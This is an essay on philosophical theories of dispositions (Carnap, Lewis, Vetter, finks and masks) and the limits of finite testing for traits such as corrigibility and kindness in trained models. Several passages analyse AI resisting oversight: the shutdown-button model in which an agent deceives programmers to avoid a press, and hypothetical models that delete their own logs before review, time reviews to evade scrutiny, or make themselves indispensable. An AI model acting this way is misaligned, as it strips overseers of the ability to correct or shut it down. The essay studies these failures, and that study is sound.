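# Dispositions in trained models and the limits of finite testing

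## Dispositions, conditionals and trained models

A disposition is a property that consists in what a thing would do in certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. Fragility, solubility and flammability are standard examples. Philosophers have long studied the subject (Aristotle wrote of *dunamis*, Locke of powers), and many of the words people now apply to artificial intelligence (AI) systems name dispositions. A developer who calls a system honest, kind or corrigible (meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off) is claiming something about how it would behave in situations it has mostly never encountered. Philosophers have argued for about a century over what such claims mean and what makes them true, and researchers who test AI systems have recently begun to draw on that debate.

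### The glass that nobody strikes

Suppose a wine glass sits in a cupboard for thirty years and is then melted down for recycling. It was fragile the whole time, even though nobody ever struck it and it never broke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object never has to actually behave in any particular way to have the dispositions it has. Two glasses with identical histories can therefore differ in fragility, which is puzzling because the difference lies only in what they might have done.

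Philosophers describe a disposition by its stimulus condition, the circumstance in which it would show itself (such as being struck), and its manifestation, the behaviour that would result (such as breaking). Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, takes it as the general criterion of a disposition that the manifestation need not actually occur. He also ties the pair to a conditional sentence. In "if it is dropped, it will break", the if-clause gives the stimulus condition and the main clause the manifestation.

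Everyday words for dispositions seldom specify both the stimulus and the manifestation. A fragile thing may shatter, crack or collapse in response to a blow, a twist or a shake. Philosophers therefore separate conventional dispositions, which have a simple name such as "fragile", from canonical ones, whose description states the stimulus and the manifestation, such as the disposition to break in response to being struck. David Lewis proposed first translating the everyday word into one or more canonical descriptions and then asking what those descriptions mean. If the translation yields many stimulus-manifestation pairs for a single word, the disposition is multi-track. The translation is easy for "soluble in water" but much harder for "kind".

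A disposition usually has a causal basis, which is something inside the object that explains its behaviour. The glass's molecular structure, together with the blow, causes it to break. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson gave the usual definition in 1982, on which the causal basis is the property that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation or, if the disposition is probabilistic, for the relevant chance of it. Philosophers still disagree about whether fragility is the molecular structure itself or the further property of having some structure that plays this causal role.

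Dispositions are traditionally contrasted with categorical properties such as shape. A thing is round because of how it is now. But D. H. Mellor pointed out that triangularity also supports a conditional, since anyone who correctly counted a triangle's corners would get three, and some philosophers hold that all properties are fundamentally dispositional. The rough contrast is still enough for the purposes of testing, because an observer can see whether a plate is round but has to strike it, or infer the answer from something other than its breaking, to learn whether it is fragile.

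### Carnap's match

Early in the twentieth century, empiricist philosophers hoped to define all scientific vocabulary in terms of observable events. Dispositional terms were hard to define this way, and Carnap explained why in *Testability and Meaning* (1936). The obvious definition of "soluble in water" is "whenever it is in water, it dissolves". In the logic available to Carnap, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true if A never happens. By this definition, a wooden match that burnt up yesterday without ever touching water was soluble. Wood is not soluble, so the definition is wrong.

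Carnap replaced the definition with what he called a reduction sentence, which puts the test condition first:

*If a thing goes into water at some time, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves at that time.*

The burnt match no longer counts as soluble, but it does not count as insoluble either, since the sentence applies only to things that have been put in water. Carnap accepted this and spoke of a "region of indeterminateness" around the word, which scientists can shrink by adding laws. One such law is that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both not. Other pieces of wood have been put in water and failed to dissolve, so the law makes the match insoluble. A substance that has never been put in water remains undetermined. One could close the gap by decree, counting as soluble either only the things that have dissolved or those things and every untested thing.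 Carnap rejected both options because scientists want to leave these cases open until further research decides them.

On Carnap's method, the word has no meaning yet in cases that no test or law covers, so a later test could not reveal whether it already applied. When scientists extend a law to such cases, they are partly deciding how to use the word. Many philosophers found this hard to accept, because the match seems to have been insoluble all along, whatever anyone had found out about other matches.

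By the 1950s most philosophers had concluded that the trouble lay in the kind of "if" that Carnap used, and they turned to counterfactual conditionals, statements of what would happen if something were the case. "If the match had gone into water, it would have dissolved" is false, as it should be, even though the match never went into water. The connection between dispositions and counterfactuals had been obvious from the start, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers neglected it for so long partly because they had no proper theory of what makes a counterfactual true. Robert Stalnaker and Lewis supplied one around 1970: roughly, "if C were the case, M would happen" is true when M happens in the possible situations most like the actual one among those where C holds.

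The result is the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed in some form:

*A thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case.*

The analysis gives the right answer for the glass in the cupboard and for the match. But it has counterexamples, such as a fragile glass packed in foam, which would not break if someone struck it. Philosophers have spent decades repairing the analysis or defending it against such cases. It is still the natural place to begin, because it makes clear that a disposition is a fact about what would happen, and that an object can have one without anything happening.

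### What a trained model is

The AI systems discussed here are trained models. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. When training ends, the weights stop changing, so the network is then a fixed function from inputs to outputs.

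The input to a language model, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, is text, which a program called a tokenizer cuts into tokens (words or parts of words). The network uses these tokens to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it out. The system then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers even though the weights have not changed.

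Developers usually put a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", before a user's question, and they may add filters that block some inputs and outputs. This raises the question of what exactly has the disposition. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), identify the model with the core function that the weights compute, and count the tokenizer, the sampling method and the system prompt as background conditions. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, remarks instead that different temperature settings give different probabilities and so in effect different models. Harding and Sharadin regard the choice as largely a convention, and suggest treating as part of the model whatever stays the same across all its evaluations. The choice still matters,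 because a bare set of weights may be disposed to give dangerous advice when the same weights behind a system prompt and a filter are not. A test result is therefore ambiguous unless the report states which of these was tested.

Neither testing nor deployment changes a model's weights, so the causal basis is the same in both. The weights, together with the input and the sampling settings, fix the probability of every possible output, which is what the 1982 definition requires of the basis of a probabilistic disposition. In testing, evaluators choose inputs, run the model on them and score the outputs. In deployment, the inputs come from whoever has access to the model and are not chosen in advance. Most language models limit the length of their inputs, so the number of possible inputs is finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs exactly 100 tokens long.

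Models are much easier to study than glasses in one respect, because a model can be run again from the same state, while a broken glass can't be used to test a lighter blow. Beckers gives the example of a model that answers "Blue" when asked for its favourite colour. To find out what it would have said if the question had been about food, he says, we can ask it about food. When the temperature is zero, the model behaves at least approximately as a plain function, and nobody disputes this. When sampling is random, other researchers have argued that the counterfactual answer should depend on the random draw that produced "Blue", which would require access to the inner workings of the sampling. Beckers replies that their method favours counterfactual answers close to the actual one, which suits some purposes and hinders others. On his own account, the actual answer makes no difference, and the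 probability that the model would have given answer *y*\* to prompt *x*\* is the probability that it gives *y*\* when someone runs it on *x*\*.

If he is right, we can directly check the conditional in the simple conditional analysis for any single prompt, as often as we like, provided that the rerun reproduces the condition of interest. "Would give this answer" becomes "would give this answer with a certain probability", which repeated runs can estimate. Testing for a trait such as honesty remains hard because the trait covers far more prompts than anyone will ever run.

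### Capabilities and propensities

Harding and Sharadin apply a conditional of this kind to what models *can* do. They adapt an old proposal about human abilities, that a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. They think most machine-learning practitioners hold that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, and they object that this view counts accidental successes as capabilities. In their example, a man called Kevin sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has seen every vase in the test before and remembers its label. A model can also succeed by accident. If a user tells it to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, its correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

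On their definition, a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at the task. Being "directed at the task" stands in for trying, and they give a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the task changes (24 in place of 23) and stay the same when only the wording changes ("plus" in place of the plus sign). In an evaluation, they would discard the outputs that fail this test and score the rest. They acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions, and that for some tasks, such as translation, nearly any change to the input changes the task.

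The definition requires success under only *some* set of conditions, so a single favourable set-up can establish a capability. Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests, and users then find a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets it to comply. On Harding and Sharadin's view, the jailbreak reveals a capability the model already had. Showing that a model lacks a capability is far harder, because the model has to fail under every set of conditions.

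Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat both capabilities (what a model *could* do) and propensities (what it *would* do) as dispositions, and distinguish them by what makes the behaviour vary. A capability varies with the demands of the task, such as the number of digits or steps in an arithmetic problem. A propensity varies with the incentives in the situation. For example, the chance that a model does something harmful may depend on whether the prompt presents the act as justified, whether the user seems malicious or vulnerable, or whether there are signs that someone is watching. Both can be written as p(*v* | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour *v* given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, therefore reflects the disposition only in a narrow range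 of situations, and Voudouris and colleagues complain that evaluators routinely treat the score as the disposition itself. They want evaluators to vary π deliberately and map how the behaviour changes, though they concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features of a situation matter.

The distinction seems useful for prediction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that adding measures of propensity to measures of capability improves predictions of how well systems perform. The distinction also affects how evaluators treat refusals. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, if a model refuses to explain how to pick a lock, an evaluator who wants to know whether it *can* explain discards the refusal, since the model was not trying. An evaluator interested in propensities keeps the refusal, because it is the behaviour under study, and asks what the model would do if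 the user claimed to be a locksmith, grew desperate, or seemed to be the only one who would ever see the answer.

Corrigibility and kindness are propensities in this sense. In Carnap's reduction sentence, solubility carries no date, so one immersion settles whether an object is soluble. One kind answer settles very little, because the claim that a model is kind covers situations that differ in every respect that might affect its kindness. Carnap observed that a general statement with unlimited instances can become better confirmed with each new instance but never completely confirmed, while a single contrary instance refutes it. If a trait is a set of facts about what a model would do, it is unclear what a test record, which is a finite list of things the model did, can show about that trait.

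## Why corrigibility and kindness cover no fixed list of situations

Corrigibility and kindness cannot be reduced to a list of situations, each with its proper response. If they could, a list of test results could completely settle whether a model had them. Even a word as simple as "fragile" illustrates part of the reason they cannot.

### Finding the stimulus and the response

Examples in Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) suggest that his first step, finding the right stimulus and response for an everyday word, has no general method. We might define a poison as a substance disposed to cause death if someone swallows it, but the stimulus should be "swallows it without its antidote", and the response needs correcting too. HIV kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences so that other infections cause death. People still call it a lethal virus, so the response for "lethal virus" is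 an early death by any route. "Fragile" is stricter, since a fragile thing has to break through a certain direct and standard process, though Lewis is unsure whether this is part of the word's meaning or only something people take it to imply.

Lewis thinks such corrections concern particular words, and that we learn nothing from them about dispositions in general. That is reasonable if the aim is a theory of dispositions. A tester cares more about the particular words than the general theory, because no one can test whether a model is corrigible until someone has worked out what a corrigible model should do, and when.

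### Dispositions with many tracks

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle drew attention to words that don't fit this treatment. *A Defence of Dispositionalism* (Owens, 2014) traces to him the view that being in a mental state, such as believing something, is just having certain dispositions. Ryle did not think that each mental word stood for one stimulus and one response. Even hardness has many manifestations: a hard object resists deformation, makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts you if you walk into it, and makes a rubber ball bounce. His best-known example is the pride of Elizabeth Bennet. Jane Austen had to present her heroine's actions, words, thoughts and feelings in many situations to show what kind of pride it was, because no single type of reaction amounted to it.

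A disposition with many tracks can still be testable. *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties* cites Mellor's example of mass. A body of mass *m* is disposed to accelerate at *f*/*m* under any force *f*, and also to attract another mass *m*′ at distance *r* with a force proportional to *mm*′/*r*². Mass therefore covers infinitely many situations, but two short formulas give the body's behavior in all of them. Anyone who has measured *m* once can work out the rest, whereas nobody has such formulas for pride.

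Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that nearly every ordinary disposition has infinitely many tracks. She sets two conditions that a single conditional, "if *x* were *S*, *x* would *M*", has to meet if it is to characterise a disposition adequately:

1. Everything that has the disposition would *M* if it were *S*, other things being equal.
2. Whenever a thing shows the disposition, it does so by *M*-ing after being *S*.

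Fragile things break when someone hits or drops them, when a soprano sings at them, or when the temperature changes. If the conditional names only one of these triggers, say a hammer blow, it may well be true of every fragile thing, but a glass that breaks on the floor no longer counts as showing its fragility, so condition 2 fails. If the conditional groups all the triggers together as "stress", condition 1 fails, because moving a vase to a warmer room stresses it and the vase survives. Adding "other things being equal" does not help, because nothing has interfered with the vase. It has not been exposed to a trigger that breaks it, and the general conditional gives no reason to favour one trigger over another.

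Even the disposition to break when struck has more than one track, Vetter argues, because blows come in degrees. Suppose that a vase, Ming, breaks at 5 newtons or more, while the things that count as fragile in some context break at anything from 0.1 to 10 newtons. With a threshold of 0.1 newtons, the conditional "would break if struck with at least this force" is false of Ming, which survives a blow of 2. With a threshold of 10, Ming's breaking at 8 newtons no longer counts as a manifestation. Any threshold in between misclassifies some other vase. Only something like the disposition to break when struck with exactly 8.35 newtons has a single track, and nobody outside philosophy talks about that.

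Vetter's own remedy is to stop describing dispositions by their stimuli. On the account she prefers, a thing is fragile if and only if it *could break easily*, whatever the trigger. *Vetter on multi-track dispositions* (2025) objects that she never explains when two apparently unrelated dispositions are tracks of the same disposition. This matters more for character words, whose tracks can look quite unlike each other, than for fragility, whose tracks all end in the same sort of event. Researchers could group a trait's tracks by their causal basis, just as a single molecular structure may underlie all the ways a glass can break. This helps only if they can tie the trait to some distinguishable part or pattern of the model's weights, since the weights as a whole are the basis of everything the model is disposed to do.

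### Translating "corrigible"

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced "corrigible" as a technical term in the AI literature in *Corrigibility*. Writing about future systems intelligent enough to resist their programmers, they call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". They then give four requirements. The agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off; it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers; it should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage; and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. They introduce the list with "including at least the following", and they admit that they are not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails.

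If we take corrigibility to be, roughly, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown by legitimate overseers, a first attempt at Lewis's translation might run as follows:

1. If an overseer tells the model to stop, it stops.
2. If its developers set out to change its weights or instructions, it lets them.
3. If an overseer asks what it has done, it answers truthfully.
4. If it notices that a shutdown button or other safety measure has failed, it repairs the measure or reports the failure.
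5. If it starts another agent, it starts only one that also accepts correction.
6. If a misleading message would dissuade an overseer from stepping in, it does not send the message.

Suppose a company leaves such a model running overnight to free up storage space. The files it may delete include logs of its own past work, which the company's engineers plan to read next week before deciding whether to retrain it. Nobody has told the model to stop or asked it anything, no safety measure has failed, and the model isn't starting an agent or sending a message. A corrigible model would keep the logs or ask first, but a model could have all six dispositions and still delete them. A seventh disposition about records would cover this case, but not a model that schedules the engineers' review for the week when the only person who understands the system is on holiday, or one that gradually makes itself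 so necessary to the payroll that nobody dares switch it off.

The fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues, that the agent preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, does cover all of these cases, because it names no particular stimulus. But to apply it, a tester must already be able to recognise, in any situation, which actions would weaken that ability, and this is most of what there is to know about corrigibility. Vetter describes a similar choice for fragility, in which specific conditionals leave cases out and a general one gives little guidance.

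The general conditional also goes wrong in a different way here. Take "if an overseer tried to correct the model, it would cooperate". This is true if the model cooperates in the closest possible situations in which an overseer tries to correct it, and those will mostly be routine, such as a bug fix or a cancelled job. A model that would resist only if it had a copy of itself running on a server its developers did not know about makes the conditional true, although hardly anyone would call it corrigible. With "fragile", the general conditional was too easy to falsify. With "corrigible" it is too easy to satisfy, because a glass is fragile if some ordinary blows would break it, whereas a corrigible system has to accept correction across the board. (How many exceptions the word can tolerate is a question about normal conditions.)

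Even a single, sharply defined stimulus brings others with it. Soares and colleagues study a toy case in which an agent acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent maximises expected utility, meaning the average of the values it assigns to the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that it assigns value *v* to carrying on with its task and value *c* to shutting down once someone has pressed the button, and that it would rather shut down than carry on after a press. So it always obeys the button. Let *p* be the probability of a press if the agent behaves normally. It can also interfere, for instance by deceiving the programmers, which lowers that probability by δ but costs the agent χ in its ordinary work. Interfering is then the better choice for the agent whenever

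δ(*v* − χ − *c*) > (1 − *p*)χ.

If *c* is low enough, the inequality holds, and an agent with a flawless disposition to shut down when the button is pressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it. If *c* is too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by deliberately doing harm. Setting the two values equal solves the problem in this simple example, but in 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements for the button, including that the agent pass the disposition on to any new agents it creates.

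Soares and colleagues also considered adding penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button. They object that an agent with a motive to mislead its programmers would then look for ways to influence their beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of "deception". The same worry applies to any list of canonical dispositions that a developer trains into a system. They would prefer a system that never has the motive to resist, which would also cover unlisted situations. This would not make the trait easier to test, however, since the evidence that a system lacks a motive is still what it does, or would do, in particular situations. The number of situations also grows as systems improve. Soares and colleagues write that the problem arises only once an agent can consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or building successors without a button.

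### Kindness, and two ways of being open-ended

The responses in the list for corrigibility resemble one another, since they all amount to letting the overseers do their work, but kind responses can differ completely. Kindness to a friend whose father has just died may mean sitting with her and saying very little. If the same friend is about to send her employer a furious resignation letter, it may mean interrupting her. Someone who asks a chatbot what it thinks of his novel deserves frank criticism if he has a year to revise it, and perhaps something gentler if the book went to the printer this morning. The right answer to the same request changes with the circumstances, so a translator can't list one fixed response to it. Writing "responds with appropriate concern" in every row doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't specify which response is appropriate.

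Both words are also open-ended because people disagree about where they apply. Suppose the hospital that runs a model tells it to keep working, while the firm that built it orders it to shut down. People would disagree about which is the legitimate overseer, and no amount of data about the model would settle the question. People also disagree about the scope of kindness. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* argues that our ordinary standards for virtue have a restricted social scope, which suggests that people may call someone kind mainly for how he treats those around him. Others may reasonably object that his treatment of strangers ought to count.

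Nearly everyone who understood the situation would agree that the model that deletes its own logs had not behaved corrigibly, even though no one had thought of the situation beforehand. We could end every dispute about the word by stipulating, for example, that the only legitimate overseer is the head of a particular team and that corrigibility means only stopping when she says so. She could still say so during any task, in any wording, with anything at stake, and whatever the model believed about whether she would notice if it carried on. This unbounded range of situations is enough to make finite testing difficult, even if no one disputed the meaning of any trait word.

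### What psychologists found about people

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with human character in the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May directed the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University. The inquiry lasted five years, and Maller, in *General and Specific Factors in Character*, counts it among the most extensive studies of its kind. In the first part, reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne, May and colleagues gave some eleven thousand schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal in classrooms, at home, at parties and in athletic contests. In one procedure, the researchers collected a written test, secretly copied the answers, and returned the papers with a key so that the children could mark their own work. Any changed answer showed that the child had cheated.

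A child's honesty in one situation correlated with honesty in another at only about 0.2, so one situation accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in another. Averages over many situations correlate much more strongly. If every pair of situations correlates at *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) as the correlation between a child's average over *k* situations and the same child's average over *k* others. With *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, this is about 0.71. So "honest" could be a fair description of a child's record over many occasions and still be nearly useless for predicting what the child will do in tomorrow's spelling test. The formula assumes that the new situations are of the same general sort as the old ones.

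Low correlations of this kind helped start a long dispute in psychology over whether personality traits exist. Many readers took Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) to deny that people show any consistency, which he later called a misunderstanding. With Yuichi Shoda and others, he later developed a model in which the consistency lies in a pattern of if-then statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), they recorded how children at a summer treatment camp behaved when a peer teased them, a peer approached them or an adult warned them. One child, unlike another, was unlikely to become verbally aggressive when teased. Each child's behaviour varied between situations, but Mischel and Shoda held that the pattern of variation was stable and characteristic of the child. They also argued that the "if" must describe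 a situation by the features that matter to the person. A man may respond to criticism in the same defensive way at the bowling alley and at the office, and an observer who sorts his behaviour by location will miss the pattern.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris drew a more sceptical conclusion. They doubted that most people have what Doris called global character traits, which a person shows reliably both in repeated situations of the same kind and across very different situations that call for the trait. They relied on experiments about helping and harming. In one, 88 per cent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped to pick up dropped papers, against 4 per cent of those who had not. In another, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room, and 70 per cent of those who were alone tried to help, against 7 per cent of those sitting with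 a stranger who ignored the noise. In one version of Stanley Milgram's study, 65 per cent of participants obeyed an experimenter's instructions to the point of giving an innocent person what they believed were lethal electric shocks. Harman and Doris argued that such trivial features of the situation would not make so much difference if most people were compassionate, and concluded that most people do not have compassion as a global trait. They accepted that people have local traits, tied to narrow kinds of situation, and Doris allowed that a few people might be truly virtuous.

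Critics have attacked this argument in several ways. The dime study had replication problems, and laboratory emergencies may be a poor guide to real ones. Philpot and colleagues examined 219 video recordings of public aggression in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them, although an average of about sixteen bystanders were present. John Sabini and Maury Silver attributed much of the behaviour to fear of embarrassment, which is itself a disposition, though not an admirable one. Others suggest that Milgram's participants felt compassion but that another virtue, such as obedience, outweighed it. *The Fundamental Attribution Error and Harman's Case against Character Traits* (Clarke 2006) disputes a further argument of Harman's, which rests on the finding that people overestimate how much character affects other people's behaviour.

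A common reply accepts most of the evidence but denies that it matters. DePaul remarks that Plato would have predicted much the same results, since he and Aristotle thought virtue was rare. Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, objects that the experiments test the wrong idea of character. Virtues in the traditional sense are dispositions to respond appropriately to one's situation in judgment and feeling as well as in action, and people who behave inconsistently may have traits but fall short in practical reason. This seems right as a defence of the concept, but the experimental results are still a reason for caution in inferring how a person will behave in one setting from how they behaved in another.

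### Broad and narrow trait words for models

The experiments with people don't show how any model behaves, but each side of the dispute suggests a way to describe models. A follower of Doris would avoid "corrigible" and report local traits, such as "stops when a user cancels a coding task". This limits the report to what testers have examined, but it assumes that they have divided up the situations correctly. If Mischel and Shoda's point carries over to models, the evaluator's category of "coding tasks" may have no effect on the model's behavior, while something that occurs in both coding and conversation, such as a task being nearly finished, may have a large effect. A narrow trait based on the wrong category can mislead readers as much as a broad one.

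Mischel and Shoda's approach would have evaluators report a profile of if-then statements, much like the mapping that Voudouris and colleagues recommend. Such a profile is easier to draw up for a model than for a child at a camp, because evaluators can rerun the model, but it covers only the situations that someone has thought to include. To predict behavior in other situations, evaluators need some explanation of the profile, as Mischel and Shoda explained theirs by beliefs, desires and goals.

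DePaul and Kamtekar would keep the broad word as a standard. By that standard, calling a model corrigible is a strong claim that may be true of few models or none, and good behaviour in a handful of settings is weak evidence for it. This seems the most useful reading of corrigibility, since overseers want the trait precisely for situations nobody foresaw. A Milgram participant whose compassion gave way to a competing virtue may still be compassionate, but a model that accepts shutdown except when some other good aim outweighs it lacks much of what its overseers wanted. A corrigible model need not obey every order, however, and could refuse to deliver the shocks while still letting its developers switch it off.

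Narrower descriptions also cover no fixed list of situations. "Stops when a user cancels a coding task" covers many different conditions, just as "breaks when struck" covers blows of different force, a point Vetter considered. The user may cancel in the first minute or the tenth hour, politely or angrily, when stopping does no harm or when it leaves a database half rewritten, and a model may respond to any of these differences. An evaluator who tries ten cancellations has tested only ten of these conditions.

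## Finks, masks and mimics: when behaviour misrepresents a disposition

Even in the ten conditions that an evaluator has tried, the model's behaviour may not match its disposition, because something else may have produced or prevented the behaviour. Philosophers use such cases as counterexamples to the simple conditional analysis, which says that a thing has a disposition if and only if it would show the corresponding behaviour in the relevant conditions. Each counterexample refutes one direction of the "if and only if". In testing, this means a model can behave well despite having a bad disposition, or badly without having one.

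### A wire that changes on contact

A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In 1994 C. B. Martin published the example of a dead wire connected to a machine he called an electro-fink, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. Anyone who tests the wire sees current flow, but the wire is dead when no conductor is touching it. The conditional "if a conductor touches the wire, current will flow" is then true even though the wire lacks the disposition. The disposition therefore can't be inferred from the conditional.

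Martin's machine also has a reverse cycle, which makes a live wire dead the moment a conductor touches it. The tester sees no current and concludes that the wire is safe, although it was live until the test began. This time the inference from disposition to conditional fails. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish when put to the test, but Hájek notes in *Minkish dispositions* that other philosophers call this case a "reverse fink". *Unfinkable dispositions* gives an ordinary example, in which someone stands ready to douse a flammable object with water as soon as a flame comes near it.

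Lewis argues in *Finkish Dispositions* that a fink need not act instantaneously, because many dispositions take time to manifest. Suppose the manifestation is a current strong and long enough to electrocute someone. A fast circuit-breaker can then serve as the electro-fink. Current begins to flow, the breaker cuts it, and nobody dies, although the wire was disposed to kill. This answers the objection that the wire shows its disposition if the machine takes any time to cut the power, since some current flows, and that the example otherwise relies on instantaneous causation, about which our intuitions may be worthless.

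Someone might say that the wire has a more complicated disposition, which includes going dead on contact. Lewis replied with a story about a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. If anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it sturdy, but so far he has done nothing to it. The glass is an exact duplicate of fragile glasses from the same production line, so if a thing's dispositions depend only on its inner properties and the laws of nature, this glass is fragile too. The disposition that protects it belongs to the sorcerer. Lewis made the same point about Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with only because of a disposition that belongs to his very big brother.

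### Packing, antidotes and boron rods

Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described cases in which an object keeps its disposition throughout the test but does not manifest it. In Johnston's example, a glass surrounded by packing material does not break when struck. The glass is still fragile, because the packing has not altered its structure, so the inference from disposition to conditional fails, as it did with the reverse-cycle fink. Johnston called the packing a mask, and Bird called such things antidotes.

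Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, distinguishes finks from antidotes. A disposition manifests when its causal basis and certain surrounding conditions work together. A fink removes the causal basis, whereas an antidote interferes with the surrounding conditions. For example, someone who has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, may survive a dose that is as poisonous as ever. Schrenk, in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, repeats Bird's example of a pile of uranium above its critical mass. The pile is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction, but a safety mechanism inserts boron rods when the radioactivity rises. The rods absorb the radiation, so an observer who saw only a quiet pile might think it harmless.

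Since an antidote acts on the surroundings, it can be in place long before the stimulus, while a fink has to act between the stimulus and the manifestation. A fink also changes the object, so the sorcerer's glass is sturdy once he has cast his spell, but the packed glass will break the next time someone takes it out and drops it. A tester who wants to predict later behaviour therefore needs to know which one was present.

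Masks can also be partial. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, notes that a lid keeps in most of the heat of a cup of tea, and that bubble wrap might lower a glass's chance of breaking from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. The wrap is a mask even if the glass breaks, since otherwise nobody could know whether a glass was masked until after dropping it. Turyn also cautions that an outcome can fail to occur without a mask. A fair coin has a disposition to land heads half the time, and nothing masks that disposition when it lands tails.

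### The Hater of Styrofoam

A thing can also show the typical behaviour without having or acquiring the disposition. In an example that Lewis credits, roughly, to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it. The Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, rushes over and tears the dish apart. An observer who strikes the dish and records the outcome will find that it breaks, yet styrofoam is not fragile. The inference from conditional to disposition fails, as it did for the dead wire, but the wire becomes live while the conductor touches it, whereas the dish never becomes fragile.

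The Hater is a mimic, something that produces a disposition's typical behaviour in a thing that lacks the disposition. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, cites another example from Toby Handfield and Bird, an iron cooking pot with a grenade attached. The grenade has a sensitive detonator, so the pot would break if someone struck it, even though iron pots are not fragile.

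### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis thought Martin had refuted the simple analysis, but he wanted to repair it. His starting point was that a finkish disposition vanishes because its causal basis vanishes. A somewhat simplified version of his reformed analysis runs:

*A thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it has some inner property B such that, if C were the case and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to M.*

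The sorcerer's glass has molecular structure B. If someone struck the glass and it kept that structure, the blow and the structure would together break it. The analysis therefore correctly counts the glass as fragile, even though it would in fact lose that structure when struck. The dead wire has no inner property that would combine with a touch to make current flow. It acquires one only on contact, so the analysis correctly counts it as dead.

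Each clause is needed. Without the requirement that C and B jointly cause the manifestation, B could be the dead wire's colour, which the wire keeps while it conducts. Lewis also requires B to include everything that the thing's inner properties contribute to the cause. Otherwise a glass with half of a fragile structure would already count as fragile if a blow would give it the other half. He rejected the simpler supposition that all the glass's inner properties stay the same, because a glass that did not change internally could not bend, vibrate or crack, and so could not break.

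The repair does not help with masks. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure when struck and still does not break, so the reformed analysis implies that it is not disposed to break when struck. The analysis also has trouble with mimics. The dish keeps the microstructure that gives it its distinctive sound, and the blow and the microstructure together cause it to break by bringing the Hater. By Lewis's definition, the dish is therefore disposed to break when struck.

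Lewis did not think this was a serious problem. We can say that an antidote masks a poison's disposition to kill, or that the poison is disposed to kill *if swallowed without its antidote*, and he thought the difference was perhaps only one of "book-keeping". He also thought the word "fragile" might require a standard process, and the Hater's intervention on the dish is not that process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a tension here, because the packed glass also has duplicates on the shop shelf that are disposed to break when struck. If comparison with duplicates shows that the sorcerer's glass has this disposition, it should show the same for the packed glass, so the problem is not just one of book-keeping.

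### Choi and Gundersen's defence

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen have defended the simple conditional analysis itself. They deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. It is instead disposed to break when struck in the absence of the packing, and the conditional for that disposition is true. Likewise, the dish within earshot of the Hater is disposed to break when struck, though not to break when struck in his absence. They treat finks the same way, so one idea covers all the counterexamples, while Lewis needs several. Choi can still call the packed glass fragile, because he takes "fragile" to refer to breaking in the standard way when struck without such interference.

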